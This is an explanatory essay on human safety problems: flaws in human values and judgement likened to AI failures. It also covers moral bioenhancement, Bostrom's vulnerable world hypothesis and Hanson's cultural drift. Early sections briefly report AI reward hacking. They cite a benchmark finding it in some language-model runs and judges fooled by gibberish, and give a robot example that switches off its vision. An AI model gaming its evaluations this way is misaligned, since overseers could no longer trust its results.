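# Human safety problems: the danger from flaws in human judgement and values, with and without advanced AI

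## What a human safety problem is

A human safety problem is a failure of human reasoning or values that would count as a safety failure if an AI system showed it. Engineers worry that an AI system will behave well in testing and badly elsewhere, that someone will find an input that fools it, or that it will learn to collect its reward without doing its job. People have comparable weaknesses. Someone who is kind and sensible in ordinary life may judge badly after gaining great power, in a situation nobody has faced before, or under the influence of a skilled manipulator.

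The computer engineer Wei Dai named the idea in 2018, in online discussions about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Dai thought that many researchers were trying to make AI do what people want while assuming that people are safe to obey. The definition also covers cases without AI, such as a head of state starting a nuclear war in a panic or a population taking up a ruinous new drug.

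### Three failures known from machine learning

Distributional shift is a change from the situations that shaped a mind or system to unfamiliar ones, where its responses may fail. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues gave the example of an imaginary cleaning robot whose methods, learned in an office, may be dangerous on a factory floor. They worried most about silent failures, in which the system gives no sign that it can't handle the new situation. An everyday human example is the taste for sugar, which served people well when sugar was scarce and came mostly in ripe fruit, but leads to tooth decay and diabetes now that supermarkets make sugar plentiful.

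An adversarial example is an input found or designed to make a mind or system respond wrongly. The best-known examples are photographs with changes too small for people to notice that make a program name the wrong object. Programs that judge text have the same weakness. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) is about reward models, which learn to predict which answers people will prefer, and reviews earlier work in which automated judges gave high marks to structured gibberish. Dai proposes the ineffective charity as a human counterpart. A moving appeal can convince donors that they have done a great deal of good, whether or not the money helps anyone, because it affects the part of the mind that estimates how much one's actions help others.

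The third failure is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) defines it as obtaining high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of accomplishing the task, and found it in 0% to 13.9% of runs across 13 language models, depending on the model. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot would be reward hacking if it were rewarded for seeing no mess and switched off its own vision. Issawiki's *Human safety problem*, a short reference page, suggests drug addiction as a human example. A drug supplies the pleasure that ordinarily comes with food, company or success, without any of them.

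The match between AI safety problems and their human counterparts is loose. Issawiki labels its table of counterparts speculative, and *Safety Cases* (2024) uses drugs as an example of distributional shift because ancestral humans had no access to them. Drugs fit more than one category because a new environment offers new ways to trigger old rewards, and somebody usually has a motive to look for them.

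### From Yudkowsky's proposal to Dai's posts

The concern about human safety problems predates the term. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a very powerful AI should aim at if its builders could give it any aim. He proposed that it act on idealised values, roughly what people would want with more knowledge, more thought and more of the character they wish they had, rather than simply carry out their decisions. He also distinguished "human", what we are, from "humane", what we wish we were. His proposal makes sense only if the two differ, and Dai later cited it as an early AI safety idea that took human safety problems strongly into account.

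Much of the later technical work set the gap aside. In *New safety research agenda*, Vika (2018) announced a plan from DeepMind's safety team to align AI systems by having them learn a model of what their users want. Dai asked in the comments how the team would deal with users who are safe only in a narrow range of environments. Jan Leike replied for the team that this problem was obviously important but outside the plan, which covered one AI system serving one user. Dai answered that nobody could properly define even that smaller problem without first understanding how users are unsafe.

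In December 2018, between asking the question and giving Leike that answer, Dai wrote two posts about human safety problems. In the first, Dai argued that AI designers should not assume that humans are safe and then try to show that adding AI to a team of humans keeps the team safe. Designers had an obligation to address human failings, since a careless AI design could make them worse, and an opportunity to do so, since a good one might help people to reflect. In the second, Dai warned that helpful AI might accidentally damage people's values and that people would use AI to damage each other's values deliberately. Rohin Shah, a researcher who summarised both posts in the Alignment Newsletter, agreed that the problems were real and neglected, but disagreed with Dai, mainly about remedies.

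Dai was puzzled that he seemed to be the first person to publicise such an obvious parallel. One commenter replied that people had often discussed parts of it, such as corruption by power and stimuli too strong to resist, but that few had framed them as machine-learning problems in humans. The commenter thought this framing productive because researchers could go through the list of known machine failures and look for a human version of each. Dai was still using the framing in November 2025, when his list *Problems I've tried to legibilize* put both corruption by power and manipulation by AI under distributional shift.

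### What the analogy adds

Dai said that the comparison with machine learning had raised his estimate of how often people would behave badly. He had thought of human failings as something like software bugs that appear only in rare edge cases. He came to think that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of possible situations, and badly outside it. In an earlier description that Issawiki preserves, he compared a human being to "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands".

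If human failings are rare bugs, a society can find them one at a time and build a safeguard against each, as it does with rules on conflicts of interest. But if sensible behaviour is the exception, it has to treat every big change in circumstances as suspect until someone has checked it, even a change that everybody welcomes.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who co-wrote a 2016 paper with Amodei, doubted that the analogy had this much content. He accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, by the standard of what they would endorse on reflection, and he had worked on the problem himself. But he asked what else the analogy was meant to show, since the human problem and its possible solutions differ in their details from those of a security hole in a machine-learning system. His remaining disagreement with Dai was mild and concerned which problems were most important and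 easiest to make progress on.

Shah objected that people can reason explicitly and often know when they are out of their depth, so they should be able to notice many situations where their quick judgements are unreliable. Explicit reasoning has also held up well in environments very unlike the ancestral one, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they learned from. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other. But both can go wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to the conclusion they already wanted, and he expected the check to fail against a manipulator much more capable than a human.

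Shah's point seems right, and it is a reason to be less confident that findings about classifiers apply directly to people. The analogy still gives a reason to suspect that the safe region is small, but measuring the region requires evidence about people.

### How values can be wrong by their own standard

A commenter on Dai's second post asked how a person's values can be mistaken if they are themselves the standard. An image classifier makes a mistake when its answer differs from the truth, or from what people see, but a person's values have no such outside standard, at least for anyone who doubts that morality is objective.

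Dai answered that a person's values make sense only within a limited range, and that their outputs beyond it are close to random, so it would be odd to treat those outputs as what the person really wants. One of his examples is a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have accidentally evolved. Is it wrong to switch the game off? Does it matter if the player saves it first but never means to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies? Human intuitions developed around people and animals, which could not be saved and resumed later. Refusing to switch anything off is not a safe default, since it may waste resources that could do more good.

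The commenter was not persuaded. He expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, and he saw no reason why he would rank them at random. If someone then talked him into a preference, he thought this would probably change his beliefs about the situations, not his values. He also asked by what standard a random ranking of alien outcomes would be wrong, if a value system did produce one.

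A toy case shows why it matters whether a person is indifferent to unfamiliar outcomes or judges them at random. Suppose a person scores familiar outcomes between 0 and 10, and each unfamiliar outcome at random between −100 and 100. A helper that searches a million unfamiliar outcomes for the best one will almost certainly find a score very close to 100, and will prefer that outcome to every familiar one. If the person instead scores every unfamiliar outcome 0, the helper will prefer the good familiar outcomes. Dai put a similar case to Leike, in which the user is an AI with sensible preferences over a narrow region and a mixture of "I don't know" and random guesses elsewhere. A helper that maximised those preferences would be following the user's values literally, but most people would not call that helping.

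When questioned, Dai moved partway toward the commenter's view. He suggested that people's values apply to their mental models of the world, not directly to the world, so when a situation is too alien to model, people cannot evaluate it at all. The danger then lies in situations that seem familiar enough to model but that people model wrongly, as with the ineffective charity. As for a standard for judging values, Dai held that some are less arbitrary than others. In his view, values learned in childhood about familiar things, or those with a deep philosophical justification, have a better claim than values produced by random extrapolation, which he likened to a value caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain.

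Shah, summarizing Dai, observed that people give a great variety of answers to hypotheticals such as the trolley problem, in which one must decide whether to kill one person to save several. This is some evidence against the indifference view, though disagreement between people doesn't show that any one person answers at random.

People may recognise afterwards that a situation made their values misfire and still be vulnerable to it the next time. A gambler may fully understand on Monday what the casino did to him on Saturday, and go back the next Saturday. Another commenter overlooked this in arguing that either people can never recognise such situations, which makes the problem hopeless, or they can, which makes them immune.

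### Corruption and ordinary change of mind

People's values change all the time, and most of the changes are harmless or beneficial. Value corruption is a change in someone's values that they would reject if they understood how it came about. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique, but quickly changed his mind when he underwent it. He knew exactly what had changed his mind and stood by the result, so this was not value corruption. A cult recruit, by contrast, may well repudiate the beliefs he formed there if he learns years later that the leaders kept newcomers short of sleep to make them agreeable.

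Two of Yudkowsky's examples help to distinguish a human safety problem from an ordinary mistaken belief. In the first, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Telling him corrects his belief without changing his values. In the second, harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and sincerely says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve and is rationalising. If the hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred does not include helping him to kill Steve, even though Fred has asked for it.

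The test gets less reliable as the distance between the present self and the later self grows. Yudkowsky distinguished wishes that a person would readily accept once someone explained them, wishes that would take long education and argument to accept, and wishes that the present person would find incomprehensible. In the last case, the present self's rejection is little evidence against a change, because a medieval peasant might reject some of the best changes in the history of morals. The later self's approval is not conclusive either, since a thorough enough corruption would also produce it. Dai also mentions the possibility, in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, that power only reveals what people were already like and does not corrupt them. Their values would then be unchanged, but the danger to everybody else would be the same.

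### Carelessness, malice and the long run

In early 2019 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo listed six separate arguments for taking AI safety seriously. One was that people might misuse powerful AI, carelessly or maliciously, for instance to invent weapons. Another, which he credited largely to Dai, was that no human is safe, where "safe" means that giving that person absolute power would lead to a good long-term future. Dai replied that these looked like two aspects of one problem. If an AI pursuing a good goal destroyed the world with an unlucky invention, he argued, everyone would call it a failure of AI safety. He asked why the same accident by humans should not be called a failure of human safety.

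Ngo defended the distinction with a thought experiment in which a few unusually wise and benevolent people govern the world, with an AI that carries out their practical instructions. This would largely solve the short-term problems of carelessness and malice. The long-term problem would remain, because nobody knows of a form of government, or a kind of mind, that is likely to work well indefinitely. A committee is less erratic than a single ruler, but as it grows it takes on the known problems of democracy, and Ngo doubted that democracy would keep working over millennia. Dai accepted the distinction and kept the broad name for both kinds of problem. He explained that he had written mostly about the long term because the short-term dangers were already widely recognised.

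The label "long-term" is slightly misleading, because the failure can come from power or strange situations as well as from the passage of time. Ngo's most vivid example was a human brain running for a billion years, whose values would very likely shift in ways the original person would not endorse. One reader proposed storing a master copy of the brain and letting each running copy govern for 30 days before replacing it with a fresh one, which would stop the slow drift. But the same reader conceded that there are probably situations strange enough that even the wisest group would choose badly if it held absolute power for a short time.

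### Three situations

The seriousness of these problems depends on the circumstances, and three situations differ in important ways. In the first, there is no advanced AI. Dai accepted that new technologies and new addictions would keep arriving anyway, and people would meet them with the judgement they already have. In the second, there is aligned AI, which tries to do what its user or owner wants, whether or not that is good. Such an AI could give people power and novelty faster than their moral thinking can adjust, but it could also help them think. In the third, many AIs serve rival owners. Each owner then has a motive for value manipulation, which means deliberately trying to change other people's values by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, and an AI perfectly aligned with its owner would help.

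## The case that people cannot be trusted with powerful technology, with or without AI

The idea that human flaws endanger civilisation is older than the debate about AI and does not depend on it. People's morals change slowly, while the damage one person or government can do grows quickly. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that this mismatch could be fatal and that people may need biological treatment to improve their morals. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in 2019 that improving people would give only slight protection, and considered mass surveillance and world government instead.

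### Old morals and new weapons

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) note that for nearly all of human history people lived in groups where everyone knew everyone, and their tools affected only their surroundings and the near future. Drawing on evolutionary biology and psychology, they hypothesize that human moral feelings still fit those conditions rather than today's. People care most about family and friends, care more about one identifiable victim than about many statistical ones, and give little weight to harm that lies decades away.

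Persson and Savulescu use climate change as an example of how people can do great harm with technology without intending to. Each person's contribution is too small to notice, so people feel little guilt about it and can't effectively shame one another, according to a blog post from Oxford University Press. The worst effects also come too late to feel urgent. In *Book review*, a review of Persson and Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Sotala (2012) describes the difficulty as a coordination problem. Individuals and states would all have to make sacrifices for everybody's benefit, but the sense of fairness that leads people to do this for those they know is much weaker between strangers.

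Weapons of mass destruction need a separate argument, because here a few people are enough. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five steps of Persson and Savulescu's 2008 paper, which amount to this:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions.
3. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to, but a population of billions is bound to include some, unless humanity becomes much more moral.
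4. No existing method could improve people that much, and none is likely soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore bad in one respect, and making scientists cleverer increases this badness until effective moral enhancement exists.

Persson and Savulescu use "moral enhancement" to mean improving people's moral motives, chiefly altruism and the sense of justice. Education is the traditional method. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's page on *Unfit for the Future*, they doubt that education alone can work fast enough and want research into biological methods such as drugs and genetic modification. Some existing drugs have modest effects on moral choices, and *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* extends the ethical debate to psychedelics. The 2008 paper concluded that if safe and effective methods ever appeared, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory.

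Persson and Savulescu need to assume only that a small minority of people are malevolent and that the majority's concern for others is too narrow. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* describes Mark Walker's stronger view that humans are evil by nature.

Harris called the first step "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people within minutes in 2007, and that hardly anyone gets the chance to save 32 lives so quickly. Harris answered with Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board in December 2009. Persson and Savulescu replied that a rescuer has to wait until other people are in danger, whereas most drivers could drive into a crowd on any day. They also argued that a life depends on countless conditions, so a killer has to remove only one, while a rescuer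 who restores one has not secured the rest. A superpower could use its nuclear weapons to permanently end all worthwhile life on Earth, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody has the power to guarantee that such life continues.

Vaccines are a better counterexample, since they can protect people permanently. But it took the World Health Organization ten years in every country to eradicate smallpox, and Persson and Savulescu think that someone could start a global epidemic much faster by releasing a modified virus in the major airports. An attacker can also choose a weapon that has no vaccine, while a defender has to prepare for them all.

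They seem right about this, though it shows less about the danger than it appears to. As Persson and Savulescu themselves mention, pilots, doctors and chefs are trusted with hundreds of lives every working day. They very rarely abuse that power, and laws and security measures help to stop them. The danger depends on whether such safeguards can keep up with new weapons.

Harris also took the fifth step to mean that society should delay research on making people cleverer until it had made them morally better. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that such a delay would also slow moral enhancement, which depends on scientific progress too. Persson and Savulescu deny recommending a delay and want both kinds of research pursued together. They do speculate that technological progress became bad overall around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first made Ultimate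 Harm possible, and that it will remain so until people can handle that power responsibly.

### Freedom and the problem of who decides

Harris's main objection concerned freedom. People often know what is good and fail to do it, and he thought virtue requires being able to fail: "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He also doubted that any treatment could weaken bad aversions without weakening good ones, such as the revulsion people feel towards a torturer. He thought prejudice rests largely on false beliefs, and that education has already done a great deal to reduce it.

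Persson and Savulescu answered that using drugs to improve people's motives would not take away their freedom. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine their choices, then someone with improved motives is as free as a naturally virtuous person is today. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no drug could fully determine them either. They agreed that education helps against prejudice, but thought that hostility to outsiders often survives beneath official tolerance and breaks out when resources run short, citing Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

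The dilemma works fairly well for someone who chooses the treatment, but it doesn't deal with compulsion, for which Persson and Savulescu (2016) have a different argument. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* defends an imaginary computer called the God Machine, which predicts people's decisions and blocks only those to commit atrocities. The paper argues that the machine would leave people a great deal of freedom, and that protecting the victims justifies taking away the rest. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it denies people the possibility of choosing to try to be good. He may be right that the term doesn't fit, but whether the would-be killer deserves any moral credit hardly matters if the aim is to prevent massacres.

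It is harder to say who could safely run such a programme. A 2014 Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post, *moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable*, points out that if people are as morally deficient as the argument for moral enhancement supposes, those same people would write the rules for improving everybody. Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, expects that any biological technology for shaping behaviour would be much more likely to serve bad ends than good ones.

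Persson and Savulescu (2019) concede in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement* that they have no satisfactory solution to this bootstrapping problem. They argue that every method of moral improvement faces it, including education, and that a first success would make later ones more likely. That is true, but a bad drug might leave people unable to reject it later, while pupils can still reject a bad curriculum.

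### Whether institutions can do the work

The philosophers Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), accept that morality evolved in small, competing groups, but argue that it is still flexible because evolved traits can depend on circumstances. Some water fleas grow armour only if they detect traces of predators in the water. Buchanan and Powell think that hostility to outsiders develops similarly, in response to signs of threat such as infectious disease, scarcity and alarming beliefs about foreigners. People who grow up in safety and plenty develop less of it.

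Their evidence comes mainly from roughly the last 250 years. Britain abolished the slave trade, and then slavery in its empire, at considerable cost to itself. Governments restricted experiments on animals and built an international system of human rights. Human biology could not have changed enough in that time to explain these changes, so they credit culture and institutions. They also note that developed democracies almost never fight one another, although scholars still dispute why.

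Buchanan and Powell expect much less from biological treatment. Oxytocin, a hormone, can make people more generous and trusting, but this tends to favour members of their own group, and it may make them more hostile to others. A pill also could not correct the false beliefs about climate science that underlie much American opposition to climate policy. Treating the whole world would require enormous political cooperation, including from autocracies and terrorist groups. They argue that anyone who thinks culture is too weak to solve humanity's problems should also think it too weak to deliver the treatment.

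In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) describe their proposal as cautious. They say biological methods are probably one indispensable means of moral enhancement among several, and social reform may matter more. But foreign threats don't explain why people favour their own children, the near future or an identifiable victim, so making people safer won't remove those biases.

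They also distinguish what societies declare from what their members are motivated to do. European Union law requires full regard for the welfare of animals, yet farms in the EU breed and kill billions of them for food. In their 2019 reply they add that people who lose their fear of foreigners may trade with them for profit without caring about them, and that nobody can trade with people who will live centuries from now. Laws could force rich countries to do more for the poor and for the future, but voters who care little about either are unlikely to support such laws.

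So far the evidence favours Buchanan and Powell, because the institutions exist and have worked, while the treatments mostly don't exist. They admit that the institutions still needed may arrive too late. On their theory, tolerance depends on security and plenty, so it would be weakest during a famine, a pandemic or a war scare, when restraint matters most. This would be distributional shift on the scale of a society, and it could happen within months, without the gradual value drift that worries other writers. Even a secure, well-educated democracy has a few citizens who would kill thousands of strangers if they could.

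### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial inventions, or grey, for mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one by luck rather than wise policy.

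Nuclear weapons could have been one. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard it would be to make a bomb. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. The secret would have leaked, or other physicists would have rediscovered it, and governments could not have collected all the glass. Among billions of people, hundreds would probably have destroyed a city out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity.

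Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition combines three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Nothing can reliably settle the most serious conflicts of interest between states. And people's motives vary widely, so that many act largely from self-interest and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though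 he doesn't claim that it is true.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability, only one of which requires people of ill will. The last column of the table follows his discussion, except for the Type 0 answer, which is inferred from his definition.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | Would better motives help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Very little, because a few exceptions are enough |
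| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong reasons to use destructive power | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Yes, if the few states involved became more peaceable |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | Only where the private gain is small |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk | A physics experiment that turns the planet into strange matter | No, because nobody intends the harm |

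To illustrate Type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt that many people. If everyone became so much more altruistic that it took a 2% saving to tempt half the world, the change would prevent disaster only where the action saved between 1% and 2%.

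The residual is even harder to deal with. Bostrom estimates that halving it would reduce the Type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing people a new weapon would require. Suppose a million people are willing, and the number required is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps between one and a million. Reducing the number of willing people to 500,000 helps only if more than 500,000 are required, which has a probability of log₁₀ 2 ÷ 6, or about 5%. With a thousand willing people and three steps, the probability is 10%.

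### Surveillance and world government

Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and, Bostrom thinks, itself a catastrophe. A form of differential progress, slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, could gain time but would not help where destruction remains easier than protection. He therefore turns to policing and global governance.

Bostrom's most extreme illustration is the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch the feed and send help or police where they think it necessary. At about $140 per person per year, he calculates, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. The system could stop individuals but not states, so some dangers would also require an authority able to impose agreements on governments, which could in principle be a single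 dominant superpower. Either system would take years to build, and a black ball might give only days of warning, so he considers building the surveillance capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused.

He doesn't recommend any of this overall. Surveillance could help a despot prevent rebellion and make everybody else cautious and conventional. A world government that fell to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. That would be lock-in, where values or institutions become so stable that later generations can't correct them. Better control at home may also make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on efficient states that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Intrusive policing might also radicalise some of the people it was meant to stop.

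Both remedies give more power to fewer people. If no person is safe with absolute power, as Ngo put it, then the officials who carry out the surveillance are part of the danger. Bostrom's imaginary system has AI and human overseers to prevent abuse by its officers, but those overseers would be little use if the government above them had gone wrong. The remedies would also be hard to adopt. Governments agreed for decades that nuclear war would be a disaster, and still managed only limited disarmament. Buchanan and Powell's complaint about moral enhancement applies here too, because the remedies require more cooperation than the world has ever achieved.

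### An illustration of many actors and small chances

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how many actors could cause one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 1,000 people or groups could each cause a catastrophe, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000, or about 1%. The chance of a century without one is about 37%.

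| Actors | How they act | Yearly risk | Chance of a century without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Independently | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1,000 | Independently | 1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Independently | 9.5% | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | In ten blocs of 100, whose members always act together | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1,000 | All together or not at all | 0.001% | 99.9% |

Each actor has the same very small chance of doing something terrible in the first row and the third, but as the technology spreads from 100 actors to 10,000, a catastrophe within the century goes from fairly unlikely to almost certain.

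Whether actors decide independently matters just as much. In all three rows with 1,000 actors, the average is one destructive act per century. When the actors move together, those acts come in rare clusters, so most centuries have none and the bad ones are far worse. Real actors probably fall somewhere between acting independently and moving together. Rival governments react to the same crisis, and Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack by an individual would give other people the idea.

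Better people would help in some of these cases. With 1,000 independent actors, halving each one's chance of causing a catastrophe raises the chance of a century without catastrophe from 37% to 61%. Bostrom expects much less from halving the residual, because he allows for the possibility that there are far more dangerous people than a catastrophe requires. With a million independent actors, halving each one's chance would still leave less than a 1% chance of getting through a single year without catastrophe.

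### The record since 1945

Archives and retired officials have revealed many incidents that seem to have brought nuclear war close, though Bostrom notes that scholars dispute how close. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire the torpedo and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was a false alarm.

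These incidents show that warning systems fail, and that a great deal can then depend on one person's judgement. We can't tell from them how likely war was, because nobody knows what another officer would have done. In each case, someone's judgement also held up under extreme and unfamiliar pressure, which is some evidence against the view that people behave sensibly only in familiar conditions.

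Skilled people can also be wrong without being reckless or malicious. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. More altruism would not have corrected the calculation. Harris made a similar point against Persson and Savulescu, who agreed that incompetence is dangerous too.

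Biological weapons programmes provide evidence about states' intentions. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. This shows that a powerful state will break an agreement when nobody can check its compliance, and that it may have accidents while doing so, but it doesn't show that the state would have used the weapons.

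Bostrom lists Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, with Al-Qaeda as a group that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin killed nobody. It turned to nerve gas, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. So the apocalyptic residual exists, and some of its members are organised. In this case people were protected because biological weapons were hard to make, and they would lose that protection if the weapons became easy to make.

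Anyone who makes this case also has to explain the restraint people have shown. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Only nine states have such weapons, partly because of treaties, and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme in 1969, and South Africa later dismantled its nuclear bombs. Persson and Savulescu cite Steven Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had killed as large a share of the population as wars in a typical tribal society. They accept that violence has declined, but reply that a single outbreak of it could now end life on Earth.

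Eighty-one years without nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the risk had been 1% every year, a run that long would still happen about 44% of the time. At 5% a year it would happen less than 2% of the time, so the record is evidence against very high estimates. Survivorship bias does little to explain the absence of a war that killed 15% of humanity, because most people would have survived to record it. A larger limitation is that the record covers only a handful of governments, with large staffs and a great deal to lose. It is very weak evidence of what a thousand individuals would do with the same power.

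## The case that a civilisation's values drift and go wrong on their own

A society that avoids war, accidents and tyranny can still end up with bad values. Each generation copies most of its values from the people around it, changes a few and passes on the result. This can lead to value drift, a gradual change in the values of a person or society that nobody chose or checked. Campaigners may choose particular changes, but nobody chooses their combined effect. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks drift is already damaging world civilisation. Other writers worry more about drift over much longer periods, or think our values are already seriously wrong.

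### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

Hanson's argument, which he presented in a 2024 talk, starts from the theory that culture changes through a kind of natural selection. People copy each other's habits and norms, and groups whose norms serve them well grow and attract imitators. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he pictures cultures as a cloud of points that has to stay within an "adaptive" region of ways of life. Cultures inside this region survive and multiply, while those outside shrink or die. The region moves when circumstances change, and the points wander at random. The cloud can keep up if there are many points, selection between good and bad positions is strong, and neither the region nor the points move too fast.

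Hanson says that all four conditions were good around 1700. Hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each of about a thousand people, lived largely separately and close to the edge of survival. A community that adopted a harmful marriage custom would soon be absorbed by its neighbours. Circumstances changed slowly, and most people tried to live as their parents had.

Since then, in Hanson's account, all four have got worse. Governments forced the peasant communities into one or two hundred national cultures, and the elites of those nations have since nearly merged into a single world culture. Cultures hardly ever die now, because of health, wealth and peace. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so circumstances change quickly. People admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with whether the culture will survive. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson compares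 humanity to a driver who is going faster, seeing less and steering worse, and so is likely to leave the road.

Hanson agrees that innovation is very fast in technology and business, where one person or firm can try something new alone. He worries about norms that whole societies enforce. For example, he says that only Iran allows payment for organs, so the rest of the world has almost no experiments to learn from. He likens such norms to the features that all members of a species must share to breed, which can improve only when some species do better than others. He says that more of today's life comes from fragmented habitats with many small species, such as reefs and rainforests, than from large uniform ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few big ones.

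These comparisons support the claim that variety matters, but cultures are much less separate than species. Hanson's interviewer pointed out that a company's finance department may learn more from finance departments at other companies than from its own engineers. Hanson accepted that people can experiment with some behaviours on a smaller scale than others.

### The evidence from falling fertility

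Hanson came to the idea through falling birth rates. He counted about half a dozen cultural trends that were reducing fertility, and wondered why so many had the same effect. In standard economic models of growth, innovation depends on the number of people, so it would slow to a stop as the population shrank. Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline. Small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, who have been doubling every twenty years, would dominate within a few centuries. This is arithmetically possible, since a group of 400,000 that kept doubling at this rate would pass eight billion in just under 300 years. But it would have to maintain its birth rate and retain its children as members for all that time.

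His other evidence includes rising mental illness and drug addiction, overcomplicated law, and excessive spending on education and medicine. This evidence is much weaker, because each trend has other possible causes and people disagree about whether some of them are harmful. Fertility is a better example, since a population that keeps having too few children will shrink whatever anyone thinks about it.

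*Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a generally sympathetic essay by Hanson's interviewer, doubts that this would stop innovation. The United Nations expects population to peak around 2080, and the essay gives little weight to projections that run a century or two beyond that. It also notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose model Hanson cites, called his own results "not a forecast". In Walker's interview *Robert Boyd & Peter Richerson*, the two anthropologists, who are widely regarded as founders of the study of cultural evolution, argued that formal education and scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Boyd said he would be more worried if the population were down to 100,000. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics.

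Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but doubted that it would arrive within the 50 to 100 years he thinks are left. The essay called this doubt quite pessimistic given recent progress, and it is harder to defend now. But his claim about norms doesn't depend on that forecast, because a society whose machines did all the inventing could still have norms that made its members miserable or cruel.

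Some readers have also objected to the word "drift", because birth rates have fallen steadily rather than at random. Hanson uses it for any change that selection doesn't keep in check, including change in a consistent direction. He attributes some of the fall in birth rates to badly chosen markers of status. He also suspects that people are returning to the tastes of their foraging ancestors now that hunger and war no longer force them to live like farmers. On this view, that return would also explain why the modern world has more travel, leisure, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, work, religion and self-control.

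### Why adaptive values need not be good

Most people would count more democracy and less war as improvements. A culture is adaptive if it survives and spreads, which it might do by enslaving its neighbours. Hanson thinks cultural evolution broke down during a period that overlaps heavily with the one Buchanan and Powell use as evidence of moral progress. The campaigners against slavery, and later for votes for women, closely resemble the activists Hanson blames for drift.

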